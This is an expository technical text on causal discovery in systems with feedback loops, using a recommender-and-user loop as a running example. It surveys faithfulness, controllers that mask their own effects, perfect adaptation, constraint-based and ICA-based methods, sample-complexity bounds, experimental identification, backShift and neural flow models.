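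Less is known about faithfulness in models with loops. Spirtes proved that if two variables in a linear cyclic model are not d-separated, their partial correlation is nonzero for some coefficients. The polynomial argument then shows that almost all linear cyclic models with normal disturbances are d-faithful. *Differentiable Structure Learning for Cyclic Linear Gaussian Models with Latent Confounders* (2026) shows that an algebraic form of faithfulness is typical in such models, including those with hidden common causes.

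The question is still open for simple SCMs in general. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) reported that no such result was known for σ-separation but that one was expected, and assumed σ-faithfulness in the meantime. Boeken and colleagues still listed the problem as unsolved in September 2026. Recent work on simple SCMs, such as *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation*, continues to assume σ-faithfulness.

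The proof for acyclic models is hard to extend to simple SCMs because it mixes two models, and Boeken and colleagues do not know whether a mixture of simple SCMs is simple. In the recommender example, a mixture can fail to be simple. The usual loop, with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, has a unique solution, and so does a loop with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$. If we draw the recommender's equation at random from one of the two loops and draw the user's equation separately, we sometimes get $a = 0.5$ with $b = 2$. Then $ab = 1$, and the equations almost never have a solution. A proof for simple SCMs would need another way to move from an unfaithful model to a faithful one.

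### A controller that hides its own effect

The theorems above treat unfaithful models as accidents. Kennaway (2013) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems produce such models regularly, because a controller's function is to cancel disturbances. Thermostats, cruise controls and body temperature regulation all do this.

Let $P$ be the quantity that the controller tries to keep at zero, $O$ its output, and $D$ everything else that affects $P$:

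$$\frac{dO}{dt} = -kP, \qquad P = O + D.$$

When $P$ is above zero, the controller lowers its output, and the gain $k$ determines how fast. The causal graph is $D \to P \rightleftarrows O$. Neither separation rule implies any independence among the three variables.

To find the correlation between $O$ and $P$, substitute $P = -\frac{1}{k}\frac{dO}{dt}$ into the average of their product over a period $T$:

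$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T P\,O\,dt = -\frac{1}{kT}\int_0^T O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt = -\frac{O(T)^2 - O(0)^2}{2kT}.$$

If the output $O$ stays bounded, the average of $OP$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. So does the average of $P$, which equals $-(O(T) - O(0))/(kT)$. The long-run correlation between $O$ and $P$ is therefore zero, although each directly causes the other. The calculation uses only the controller's equation, so it holds for any environment in which the output stays bounded.

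The other correlations follow from $D = P - O$. Since $P$ and $O$ are uncorrelated, the variance of $D$ is the sum of their variances. With σ for standard deviations,

$$\text{corr}(P, D) = \frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_D}, \qquad \text{corr}(O, D) = -\sqrt{1 - \frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_D^2}}.$$

Good control means that $\sigma_P$ is much smaller than $\sigma_D$, so the first correlation is close to 0 and the second is close to −1. Kennaway simulated such a controller for 1,000 seconds with $k = 100$. The disturbance had a standard deviation of 1 and varied on a timescale of about a second, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to settle. The standard deviation of $D$ was 23.2 times that of $P$, and the simulated correlations match the formulas:

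| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation from the formulas | Correlation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| O and P | In both directions | 0 | 0.002 |
| D and P | From D to P | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| O and D | None | −0.999 | −0.999 |

The disturbance affects the output only through $P$, which is almost uncorrelated with either, yet the output mirrors the disturbance almost perfectly.

A discovery algorithm could not detect its error from these data. If the disturbance is normally distributed, $O$ and $P$ are independent at any one moment, $D$ depends on each of them, and $O$ and $P$ are dependent given $D$. The graph $P \to D \leftarrow O$ implies these same relations. The data are therefore faithful to a graph in which the disturbance is an effect of the controller and the controller has no effect on what it controls. Kennaway notes that the data from each of the paper's control systems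 are faithful to some graph other than the true one, and are not faithful to the true one.

The platform that adjusts content ($A$) until interest ($S$) reaches a target of 1 is a controller of this kind. Its rule, $dA/dt = 1 - S$, makes content and interest uncorrelated over a long period. If users' conversations with friends change slowly, the platform reduces content whenever the friends become more enthusiastic, so interest barely changes.

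Kennaway calls the violation robust because it does not depend on $k$, but it does depend on the controller's output having no tendency to fade. If instead $dO/dt = -kP - \varepsilon O$, the long-run average of $P\,O$ is $-\varepsilon/k$ times the average of $O^2$. With $k = 100$ and the disturbance from the simulation, a fading rate of only $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a correlation of about −0.2 between $O$ and $P$. The ordinary recommender, with $dA/dt = -A + aS + U_A$, fades quickly, and its content and interest are strongly correlated in the running example. The argument therefore applies to controllers that keep adjusting until no error remains, and much less to agents that only react to what they observe. Many thermostats and organisms remove nearly all of the error, so this is still a large exception to faithfulness.

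### Perfect adaptation

A controller whose output does not fade also causes problems for researchers who have only equilibrium data. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) studies perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds at first to a lasting change in an input but eventually returns to its old value. The paper's simplest example is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Enlarging the drain raises the outflow. The water level then falls, which lowers the pressure, until the outflow again equals the inflow.

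One can detect perfect adaptation by applying Simon's causal ordering twice, first to the differential equations and then to the equilibrium equations. If a directed path leads from the input to a variable in the first graph but not in the second, the variable adapts perfectly. This assumes that the system settles, that each group of equations has a unique solution, and that a path in the first graph means at least a temporary effect. In the bathtub, the water level's rate of change depends on inflow and outflow but not on the level itself. At equilibrium, this equation fixes the outflow, which determines the pressure, which determines the level. The drain therefore affects the pressure and the level at equilibrium, but not the outflow. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A basic enzyme reaction, for instance, adapts perfectly, but the graphs show this only after one rewrites the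 equations.

In the bathtub's mechanism, the level causes the pressure and the pressure causes the outflow, so the equilibrium graph reverses both arrows. A discovery algorithm run on equilibrium data can reverse them too. One of the simplest, Local Causal Discovery (LCD), uses a variable $C$ that the researcher knows $X$ does not cause. If $C$ and $X$ are dependent, $X$ and $Y$ are dependent, and $C$ and $Y$ are independent given $X$, the algorithm infers that $X$ causes $Y$ and that they have no hidden common cause.

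To see what it does to the recommender, suppose that the platform's target for each user is $R + U_A$, where $R$ is a setting assigned at random and $U_A$ is other variation. Once the loop has settled,

$$S = R + U_A, \qquad A = \frac{S - U_S}{0.8}.$$

The setting $R$ is related to interest, interest is related to content, and $R$ is independent of content given interest. LCD therefore returns an arrow from interest to content, but misses the arrow from content to interest. The regression slope, $1/0.8 = 1.25$, comes from the user's equation solved for content, though an analyst would probably take it for the strength of the recommender's response.

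Blom and Mooij look for this effect in a well-known dataset on signalling in human immune cells. In the textbook account, a signal activates the proteins RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK in that order. Their model adds feedback from ERK to RAS and assumes that the last step is saturated, so that ERK's rate of change depends on the amount of active MEK but not on ERK itself. At equilibrium, ERK's equation fixes the level of active MEK, which determines RAF, then RAS and finally ERK. In the long run, a stronger signal therefore changes only ERK, while a drug that stops MEK from activating ERK changes all four proteins.

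They compare this model with a network without feedback, RAF → MEK → ERK, which Sachs and colleagues had proposed for the same data. In the experiments, a drug that inhibits MEK's activity raised active RAF and MEK and lowered ERK. The model with feedback predicts that all three will change, while the network without feedback predicts a change only in ERK. Both models correctly predict that RAF and MEK are dependent, but they wrongly predict the same for MEK and ERK, which show no detectable dependence in the data (p = 0.35) even though MEK supposedly affects ERK directly. The researchers may have measured the cells too long after stimulating them, since other experiments have found strong correlations between MEK and ERK.

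In data simulated from the feedback model, LCD finds that MEK causes RAF, the reverse of the textbook order. LCD requires RAF to be independent of the drug given MEK, but a test on the real data rejects this independence (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). The dependence is still far weaker than that of MEK on the drug given RAF (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷), and slightly imperfect adaptation would be expected to leave a weak dependence. Blom and Mooij do not claim that their model is realistic, and neither model explains the effects of another chemical in the dataset. Measurement error could also make LCD infer the wrong causal direction. The experiments therefore do not establish that perfect adaptation misled the algorithm, although the simulations show that it can.

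### What gives a controller away

One reply to Kennaway is that zero correlation is weaker than independence. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) shows that a model can satisfy faithfulness without satisfying its counterpart for covariances, and vice versa. Kennaway accepts that uncorrelated variables may be visibly related. For example, if the voltage across a capacitor follows a sine wave, a plot of voltage against current traces an ellipse. But in linear models with normal disturbances, the two kinds of faithfulness are equivalent. A linear controller facing a normal disturbance therefore makes $O$ and $P$ independent at any one moment, so even a better measure of dependence would not detect a relation between their values at that moment.

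Records over time are more useful. Over a short interval, the change in output is $-kP$ times the length of the interval, so fast enough measurements of $O$ and $P$ reveal the controller's rule without any data on the disturbance. Somewhat slower measurements can also show a strong link. If the autocorrelation of $O$ at lag δ is $e^{-\delta^2/2\tau^2}$, the correlation between $P$ and the output a time δ later is

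$$-\frac{\delta}{\tau}\,e^{-\delta^2/2\tau^2},$$

which reaches −0.61 at a lag of τ. At much longer lags it disappears. Kennaway makes the same point with simulated voltages and currents, in which almost all the information is lost once the sampling interval exceeds the time over which the voltage is correlated with itself.

Imperfect control also produces the correlation of 0.043 between $D$ and $P$. Kennaway treats this as indistinguishable from zero because unrelated series of the same length often have correlations of that size. The formula shows that the true correlation is nonzero, and a longer run would reveal it. If control reduces the standard deviation of $P$ by a factor of $r$, detecting the correlation takes roughly $4r^2$ independent observations, or about 2,200 for $r = 23.2$. Increasing $r$ tenfold would require a hundred times as many observations.

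The researcher must also be able to measure the disturbance. If $D$ is fully known, $O + D$ equals $P$ exactly, and the controller's influence is obvious. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the measured part of the disturbance accounted for 90% of its variance. The sum of this part and $O$ had a correlation of only 0.13 with $P$, because the unmeasured part still varied much more than $P$.

An experiment on the controller avoids these difficulties. If somebody holds the output fixed, $P$ varies as much as the disturbance, which in the first simulation is 23 times as much as before. Changing the fixed value by one unit then changes $P$ by one unit. If the output can't be held fixed, one can disturb $P$ and look for something that moves to oppose the disturbance, which Kennaway calls the Test for the Controlled Variable. Without this test, the results can be confusing, as when a candle placed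 near a thermostat cools the rest of the room.

Blom and Mooij prove a related result for equilibrium data. If changing a parameter in a variable's own equation has no lasting effect on that variable but does change the variables downstream of the equation at equilibrium, the system is capable of perfect adaptation. To use this result, the researcher has to know which equation the experiment changed.

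Good control therefore does little to hide an agent's responses, since a better controller's output follows the disturbance more closely. The agent's goal can also be visible. When Kennaway let the target vary, its correlation with $P$ was 0.998, although an outsider often cannot measure the target. Good control does hide the agent's effect on the thing it controls. For example, if a platform holds its users' interest steady, an analyst with occasional snapshots could easily conclude that the content has no effect on their interest.

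## What can observation alone reveal about a loop?

Even a recommender that controls nothing is hard to recognise from records of content and interest alone. Suppose that many users' loops have settled and that the disturbances are normal. Two variances and one covariance then describe the data completely, but the loop has four unknowns: $a$, $b$ and the variances of the two disturbances. For the variances of the running example, any pair of coefficients that satisfies

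$$b = \frac{1.3 - 1.64a}{1.25 - 1.3a}$$

fits equally well. The true values, 0.5 and 0.8, satisfy this equation, but so do $a = 0.2$ and $b \approx 0.98$. So do $a = 0$ and $b = 1.04$, which means no loop at all. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, makes the general point that a direct effect, a hidden common cause and feedback at equilibrium can all produce the same joint distribution, and that a larger sample does not help. To find the loop, a researcher needs records of other variables or disturbances that are not normal.

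### Independence tests

Constraint-based methods test which recorded variables are independent, with and without conditioning, and find the graphs that could produce those independences. Richardson's cyclic causal discovery algorithm (CCD) assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that d-separation is valid and that the data are d-faithful. Linear loops usually meet the last two conditions.

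Take again the linear loop in which $X_A$ and $X_S$ shift the levels of content and interest. Suppose that $X_A$ is the number of new videos on the topic and $X_S$ the number of conversations the user has had about it, and that the platform records both. CCD then works roughly as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two variables, and remove it if some set of other variables makes the two independent. Only the edge between $X_A$ and $X_S$ disappears, because these are independent without conditioning.
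2. If two variables without an edge between them share a neighbour, and the neighbour was not in the set that separated them, draw arrowheads into the neighbour. Both $A$ and $S$ receive arrowheads from $X_A$ and $X_S$.
3. For each neighbour with such arrowheads, look for a larger set that includes it and still separates the two variables. Here $X_A$ and $X_S$ are also independent given $A$ and $S$ together.
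4. Use these larger sets to mark the remaining edges. The edge between $A$ and $S$ becomes a plain line without arrowheads.

Two further steps use more distant variables but change nothing in this example. The output is a partial ancestral graph, which records the features shared by every graph with the same d-separations. An arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end, and a plain end means that it does, directly or indirectly. The line between content and interest is plain at both ends, so each causes the other.

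The independence in step 3 reveals the loop. In an acyclic graph where $X_A$ and $X_S$ both have arrows into $A$, conditioning on $A$ would connect them, whatever else one conditioned on. An acyclic model could still match the data if its coefficients happened to cancel, but faithfulness rules this out. In practice, CCD infers the independence from a test that finds no dependence, so with too few records it may report a loop that does not exist.

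The output has arrows from $X_A$ to both $A$ and $S$, but no graph in the class contains both. Richardson shows that the class has exactly two members, the true graph and one in which $X_A$ acts directly on $S$ and $X_S$ directly on $A$. So the researcher learns that there is a loop, but not whether new videos enter it through the recommender or through the user.

The number of tests grows polynomially with the number of variables when the number of neighbours per variable is capped, but exponentially with that cap. Different outputs always represent different classes, although an output may omit some features shared by all graphs in its class. *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) gives a simpler and much faster way to check whether two cyclic graphs have the same d-separations. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) extends the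 approach to hidden and selection variables.

### An acyclic algorithm on cyclic data

Suppose $X_A$ and $X_S$ are instead the gains of the recommender and the user, rather than shifts in their levels. They are then dependent given $A$ and $S$, so step 3 finds nothing and there is no longer evidence for the loop.

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) is a standard method for acyclic graphs with hidden common causes. Simulations had shown that, surprisingly, it was about as accurate on cyclic data as on acyclic data. Mooij and Claassen explain this result by proving that FCI is sound and complete for simple SCMs if the data are σ-faithful and there is no selection bias. Soundness means that the marks in its output are correct for the true graph. Completeness means that the output contains every arrowhead and plain end shared by all graphs with the same σ-separations.

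The proof uses acyclifications, the acyclic graphs that have the same independences as a cyclic one. FCI uses only independences, so it returns the same output for the cyclic graph as for its acyclifications. Existing theorems guarantee that this output is correct for each acyclification. One variable causes another in the cyclic graph if and only if it does so in at least one acyclification, so conclusions that hold for every acyclification also hold for the cyclic graph.

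When cycles are allowed, arrowheads and plain ends mean the same as in CCD's output, and a circle means that the independences do not determine whether that end should be an arrowhead or plain. An edge between two variables means only that no set of recorded variables σ-separates them, so neither has to affect the other directly.

Suppose the platform records the two gains, content $A$, interest $S$ and watch time $W = S + U_W$. FCI returns $S \to W$. Under Mooij and Claassen's rules for reading the output, interest affects watch time directly and the two have no hidden common cause. The edges from the gains to $A$ and $S$ have arrowheads at $A$ and $S$ and circles at the gains, because either a direct effect or a hidden common cause could explain them. The edge between $A$ and $S$ has circles at both ends.

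Variables on the same cycle always show this last pattern, with circles at both ends of the edge between them and matching marks on the edges that point into them from any third variable. If a pair does not fit the pattern, the two are not on a cycle together, which here rules out every pair except content and interest. But Mooij and Claassen prove that for any pair that does fit, there is a graph with the same σ-separations in which the two are on a cycle and another in which they are not. FCI can therefore rule out cycles but never confirm one, and no other method that uses only these independences can do better.

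FCI would return the same marks on the linear loop, where the variables shift the levels. It stops testing a pair once it finds a separating set, so it would never test whether $X_A$ and $X_S$ are independent given $A$ and $S$, which is the evidence that CCD uses. FCI's output would still be correct in this example, although the theorem does not cover linear loops.

Forré and Mooij (2018), in *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles*, also allow hidden common causes but search differently. They run every possible test between pairs of variables and give each result the weight $\log p - \log \alpha$, where $p$ is the test's p-value and $\alpha$ a threshold. A positive weight is evidence for independence and a negative weight is evidence for dependence. A general-purpose solver then looks for the graph that contradicts the least total weight. They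 judge a single arrow by comparing the best graph that has it with the best one that lacks it. Conflicting tests do not stop the search, and a strong dependence counts for more than a doubtful independence. With $\alpha = 0.001$, for example, a p-value of 0.5 has a weight of about 6, and one of $10^{-20}$ has a weight of about −39.

Computation limits the method to small systems. Five variables allow about a billion graphs if each pair can have no arrow, an arrow in either direction, or both, with or without a hidden common cause. Mooij and Claassen put the method's practical limit at about five to seven variables, whereas FCI can handle hundreds or thousands if the graph has few arrows. Forré and Mooij tested the method on 300 simulated systems with five recorded and two hidden variables, using 10,000 samples for each experimental setting. It found more of the true arrows as they added experiments.

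### Disturbances that are not normal

If the loop is linear and its disturbances are not normal, records of content and interest can be enough. Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis*, rewrite the equation $x = Bx + u$ as $u = (I - B)x$. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear combinations of the recorded variables that are independent of each other. If the disturbances are independent and at most one of them is normal, these combinations must be the disturbances, up to order and scale.

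To see why normality matters, take the false coefficients $a = 0.2$ and $b \approx 0.98$. They imply the disturbances

$$A - 0.2S = 1.4U_A + 0.5U_S, \qquad S - 0.98A \approx 0.85U_S - 0.30U_A.$$

These are uncorrelated, so variances and covariances cannot rule them out. But each contains both true disturbances, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which Ni uses for the acyclic case, they can be independent only if $U_A$ and $U_S$ are both normal.

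ICA does not show which disturbance belongs to which variable. For $x = (A, S)$, the true matrix is

$$I - B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping its rows and dividing each by its diagonal entry gives a second model that produces exactly the same data:

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender's equation | $A = 0.5S + U_A$ | $A = 1.25S - 1.25U_S$ |
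| User's equation | $S = 0.8A + U_S$ | $S = 2A - 2U_A$ |
| Product of the coefficients | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Effect on interest of setting content one unit higher | 0.8 | 2 |

Both candidates contain a loop. An acyclic model would need a zero in the matrix, and there is none, so we can infer the loop from the data if the assumptions hold. The method does not need faithfulness. For example, with $a = -0.8$ and $b = 0.8$, content and interest are uncorrelated, but ICA can still recover the loop if the disturbances are not normal.

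In larger systems, every reordering of the rows that leaves no zero on the diagonal is a candidate, so there can be as many candidates as there are ways to order the variables. Lacerda and colleagues simulated 15,000 observations of five variables, three of which form a loop, and their algorithm returned two candidates.

Stability can help choose among the candidates. *Local Causal Discovery with Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2024) calls a model stable if $B^t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, which means that the effects of a one-time disturbance die out. Reversing a two-variable loop inverts the product of its coefficients, here from 0.4 to 2.5, so only the first candidate is stable. If no two cycles share a variable, exactly one candidate is stable. Otherwise, there may be several stable candidates or none.

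This criterion assumes that the process moves in steps, like the daily chain. The recommender with $a = -2.5$ strongly cuts back whatever the user likes. With $b = 0.8$ the product is −2, but the loop still settles in continuous time. The other candidate has $a = 1.25$ and $b = -0.4$, with a product of −0.5. An analyst who applied the criterion would keep this second candidate and conclude that content reduces interest, when it actually raises it. Lacerda and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium data do not show how strongly a variable depends on its own previous value, even though this dependence can determine whether the process settles.

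The data must also come from settled loops or long averages. In daily records with fresh disturbances, today's interest is independent of today's $U_A$, so ICA would return a single arrow from interest to content, with a coefficient of 0.5. That arrow is correct within a day but leaves out the feedback. As Ni notes, nearly normal disturbances carry little information about direction in a finite sample.

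Hidden common causes are another difficulty. If a holiday raises both content and interest, three independent sources drive two recorded variables, and the matrix $I - B$ no longer separates them. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (Oh, Han and Park, 2026) reports that Dai and colleagues have characterised which linear non-Gaussian models with both cycles and hidden variables are distributionally equivalent, meaning they can produce the same distributions. Observation alone cannot distinguish equivalent models, however many records there are.

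### How many records does feedback require?

Oh and colleagues study linear non-Gaussian loops without hidden causes. They aim to recover only the strongly connected components and the arrows between them, rather than the full graph. This structure, called the condensation, is the same for all the candidate graphs that ICA leaves open. For the recommender, it would show content and interest as one block with an arrow to watch time.

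Let $p$ be the number of variables, $s$ the size of the largest component and $d$ the largest number of outside variables with arrows into any one component. Oh and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method needs a number of samples at least proportional to

$$s\log\frac{ep}{s} + d\log\frac{ep}{d},$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. The first term is the cost of finding out which variables belong together, and it remains even if there are no arrows between components. The second is the cost of finding the outside causes, which acyclic graphs also have. With 50 variables and $d = 1$, the expression is 9.8 for an acyclic graph, 13.3 if components can have two variables and 19.0 if they can have four. By this measure, allowing for loops of modest size up to doubles the cost.

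Their algorithm, BlockExo, looks for blocks of variables that no outside variable influences. It regresses the remaining variables on a candidate block and tests whether the residuals are independent of the block. Interest alone fails when the disturbances are not normal, because $S$ and the residual of $A$ both contain $U_A$ and $U_S$. Content and interest together pass, because the residual of watch time contains only $U_W$. The smallest block that passes is a component, and the algorithm then repeats the search on the remaining variables, adjusting for the components it has already found.

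Under suitable conditions, the number of samples BlockExo needs scales with $p$, $s$ and $d$ in the same way as the lower bound. It also depends on the strength of the relevant dependences. As a loop's coefficients approach zero, its data become indistinguishable from those of unconnected variables, so no fixed sample size is enough for every loop.

In simulations with 50 variables, Oh and colleagues compared BlockExo with an ICA-based method called Coarsening. They used pairs of variables that cause each other, either separate or sharing a variable, and counted how often each method recovered the condensation exactly in 20 runs:

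| Loops | Largest number of outside causes | Samples | BlockExo | Coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 384 | 20 | 12 |
| Overlapping | 1 | 512 | 20 | 13 |
| Separate | 2 | 512 | 20 | 14 |
| Overlapping | 2 | 768 | 20 | 20 |

Two other methods never recovered the condensation, but they are designed for the harder task of finding the arrows inside the loops as well. BlockExo took a median of 8 to 34 seconds, longer than Coarsening, and its search grows quickly with the size of the components.

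Needing only a few hundred records for a system of 50 variables is encouraging, but these simulations satisfy the method's assumptions. The condensation also puts the recommender and the user in one block, so it cannot show how either responds to the other.

### Estimating an effect without the whole graph

A researcher who wants to estimate only one causal effect may not need to find the loops. Researchers usually compare cases with the same values of certain other variables, called an adjustment set, to remove the influence of common causes. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* shows how to choose this set using independence tests, without knowing whether the graph has cycles.

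Suppose a platform wants to know whether a subscription offer makes users subscribe. It sends more offers to interested users, who are more likely to subscribe anyway. Earlier content and interest affect each other in a loop. The method looks for a variable that is related to subscribing given the adjustment set, but is independent of subscribing given both that set and the offer. Whether the user allows notifications could be such a variable, with interest as the adjustment set. Its relation to subscribing must then run through the offer, so the offer has an effect and adjusting for interest is enough to estimate it. A second rule detects when the offer has no effect. If neither rule applies, independences alone cannot determine the effect.

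Both rules were known for acyclic graphs, and the paper uses acyclifications to extend them to simple, σ-faithful SCMs. In simulations with 8 to 250 variables, the method estimated effects with less error on cyclic graphs than on acyclic ones. It was also more accurate at detecting whether there was an effect, but fewer of the adjustment sets it returned were valid. The paper does not explain this difference.

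The loops must lie among the variables that precede the treatment. The treatment may affect only the outcome, and the outcome may affect nothing else in the data. If the treatment itself is on a loop, the rule for finding an adjustment set can fail. For example, let watch time depend on both interest and content, $W = S + 0.5A + U_W$, and let $X_A$ again be the number of new videos. $X_A$ and watch time are dependent given interest, but independent given both interest and content. The rule therefore selects interest as the adjustment set and gives an effect of content on watch time of 0.5. The true effect is 1.3, because content also raises watch time by 0.8 through interest, and adjusting for interest removes that part.

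## What do experiments on a loop add?

Many pairs of coefficients fit ordinary records of content and interest, but one experiment on each variable determines both coefficients. Suppose the platform assigns content at random and holds each user's level fixed until interest has settled. Interest then no longer affects content, so the regression slope of interest on content falls from 1.04 in ordinary records to 0.8, the value of $b$. If interest is assigned at random instead, content no longer affects interest, and the slope of content on interest is $a = 0.5$. Nobody can assign a real user's interest, but a researcher can approximate this with test accounts that behave as if they had a given level of interest.

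The two experiments work even if something unrecorded affects both variables. For example, suppose holidays raise both content and interest, giving $U_A$ and $U_S$ a covariance of 0.3. The slope in ordinary records rises to 1.11, but the experiments still give 0.8 and 0.5. The researcher can then compute the disturbances from the ordinary records, as $A - 0.5S$ and $S - 0.8A$, and find their covariance of 0.3.

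With only the experiment on content, the researcher can find $a$ if hidden common causes can be ruled out, because $b = 0.8$ and the ordinary records then imply $a = 0.5$. Otherwise $a$ could be almost anything. Even $a = 0$ fits the ordinary records if the disturbances have a covariance of 0.83, so the researcher can't tell a recommender that responds to interest from one that ignores it while a hidden cause affects both content and interest.

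### Which experiments are enough?

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, give the general condition for identifying the coefficients of linear loops with hidden common causes. Each experiment randomises some variables and only observes the others. An ordered pair $(X, Y)$ satisfies the pair condition if at least one experiment randomises $X$ while observing $Y$. If the equations have a unique solution in every possible experiment and every ordered pair satisfies this condition, the covariances determine all the coefficients. If some pair does not satisfy it, there are models with different coefficients that the experiments cannot distinguish. Learning the covariance of two disturbances also requires data in which neither of their variables was randomised.

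The result does not require faithfulness. With $a = -0.8$ and $b = 0.8$, content and interest are uncorrelated in ordinary records, but randomising content still gives a slope of 0.8 for interest on content.

To see how experiments combine, add watch time, $W = S + 0.5A + U_W$, and suppose the researcher does not know this equation. Let $w_A$ and $w_S$ be the direct effects of content and interest on watch time. When the platform randomises content, each extra unit raises interest by 0.8 and watch time by 1.3. Part of the rise in watch time is direct and the rest comes through interest, so

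$$1.3 = w_A + 0.8\,w_S.$$

When a researcher randomises interest, each extra unit raises content by 0.5 and watch time by 1.25, so

$$1.25 = w_S + 0.5\,w_A.$$

The solution is $w_S = 1$ and $w_A = 0.5$. The equations can be solved because $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5$ is not zero, which is also the condition for the loop to have a unique solution.

The same two experiments do not determine the recommender's equation. Let $a_S$ and $a_W$ be the direct effects of interest and watch time on content. The experiment on interest gives $0.5 = a_S + 1.25\,a_W$, but neither experiment randomises watch time, so there is no second equation with which to solve for both effects. The true values are $a_S = 0.5$ and $a_W = 0$. A recommender that responds only to watch time, with $a_W = 0.4$, fits just as well if its disturbance is $0.8U_A - 0.4U_W$, so that content and watch time share a hidden cause. Stopping videos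 after a random time would distinguish the two models, because content would respond to watch time only in the second.

*Causal discovery for linear cyclic models with latent variables* (2010), by the same three authors, notes exceptions. For instance, if content had no effect on interest, the experiment on content alone would give content's direct effect on watch time.

Large systems need few experiments if each one can randomise several variables. According to *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (2012), also by Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, $K$ well-chosen experiments are enough for up to $\binom{K}{\lfloor K/2 \rfloor}$ variables, which is three variables for three experiments, six for four and 252 for ten. Its method can also combine studies that measured different variables, under a slightly stronger assumption about the cycles. A pair then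 counts only if the study that randomised $X$ also measured $Y$.

The learning algorithm in the first paper, LLC, solves all the available equations together by least squares. Its output can look unstable even when the real system settles. In one example, a stable three-variable system with one variable unrecorded becomes a two-variable loop with coefficients of −1.34 and 0.9. Their product is −1.21, so following the loop step by step would diverge. An analyst who kept only stable candidates, as some methods for purely observational data do, would reject the correct coefficients.

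The experimenter must also keep the randomised variables fixed while the system settles and choose their values independently of the disturbances. A platform that experiments with new content on users who already seem receptive violates the second requirement.

### Shifts of unknown size and place

Even when nobody can randomise anything, conditions may differ between months or countries. The method *backShift* (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2015) learns linear loops from such differences. It assumes that each environment adds random shifts to some of the variables, but the researcher does not need to know which variables shifted or by how much. It uses the covariance matrix of the recorded variables in each environment.

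Ni gives a short derivation. In environment $e$, let $x = Bx + u + \delta_e$, where $\delta_e$ contains the shifts. The coefficients $B$ and the covariances of $u$ are the same everywhere, and the shifts are independent of $u$ and of one another. If $C_e$ is the covariance matrix in environment $e$ and $C_0$ the one in a reference environment, then

$$(I - B)(C_e - C_0)(I - B)^{\mathsf T} = D_e - D_0,$$

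where $D_e$ and $D_0$ are diagonal matrices containing the variances of the shifts. Hidden common causes drop out because they contribute equally to both environments. The method therefore looks for a single matrix $I - B$ that makes every such difference diagonal, a procedure called joint diagonalisation.

For the recommender, this means that $A - aS$ and $S - bA$ must not gain any covariance between environments. With Δ for the change from the reference environment,

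$$(1 + ab)\,\Delta\text{cov}(A,S) - b\,\Delta\text{var}(A) - a\,\Delta\text{var}(S) = 0.$$

Each comparison gives one equation for two unknowns, so the researcher needs at least three environments. Suppose that an irregular supply of new videos adds variance 1 to content's equation in one month, and a run of news stories adds variance 1 to the user's equation in another:

| Month | Change in var(A) | Change in cov(A, S) | Change in var(S) |
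|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular supply of videos | 2.78 | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| Run of news stories | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.78 |

The two equations have two solutions, $(a, b) = (0.5, 0.8)$ and $(1.25, 2)$, the same candidates that independent component analysis leaves. The analyst again needs a further assumption, such as stability, to choose between them. Unlike independent component analysis, backShift also works with normal disturbances and with hidden common causes that stay the same. Once $B$ is known, the diagonal entries show where the shifts occurred and how large they were.

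The pattern of shifts must differ between environments. If every busy month adds equal amounts of variance to content and interest, further months only repeat the first equation. The calculation also fails if the coefficients or the hidden common causes change between environments.

### Fitting nonlinear loops

Responses are often curved, for example when interest levels off as content increases. Several recent methods replace the linear equations with $x = f(x) + u$, where $f$ is a neural network, and train it by gradient descent to make the recorded data as probable as possible. They also fit a probability for each arrow, with a penalty that favours graphs with few arrows. NODAGS-Flow (Sethuraman and colleagues, 2023) did this for cyclic graphs. It assumed normal disturbances, no hidden common causes, and experiments that fix known variables.

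The probability density that these methods maximise is

$$p(x) = p_u\big(x - f(x)\big)\,\big|\det(I - J(x))\big|,$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of slopes of $f$ at $x$. In the running example the determinant is 0.6, as before. If an analyst left it out, maximising the density would amount to running two separate regressions, and the estimates from ordinary records would be $b = 1.04$ and $a = 0.79$.

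Computing the determinant exactly for every record is slow when there are many variables, so the programs use the series

$$\log\big|\det(I - J)\big| = -\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{m}\,\text{Tr}(J^m).$$

The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The programs estimate the trace of $J^m$ by multiplying $J^m$ by random vectors. They cut the series off at a random point and give the later terms more weight so that the estimate is right on average. For the recommender, the nonzero terms are −0.4, −0.08, −0.021 and so on, which sum to $\log 0.6 = -0.51$. If $a = 2$, the determinant again has absolute value 0.6, but the terms do not shrink toward zero and the series diverges.

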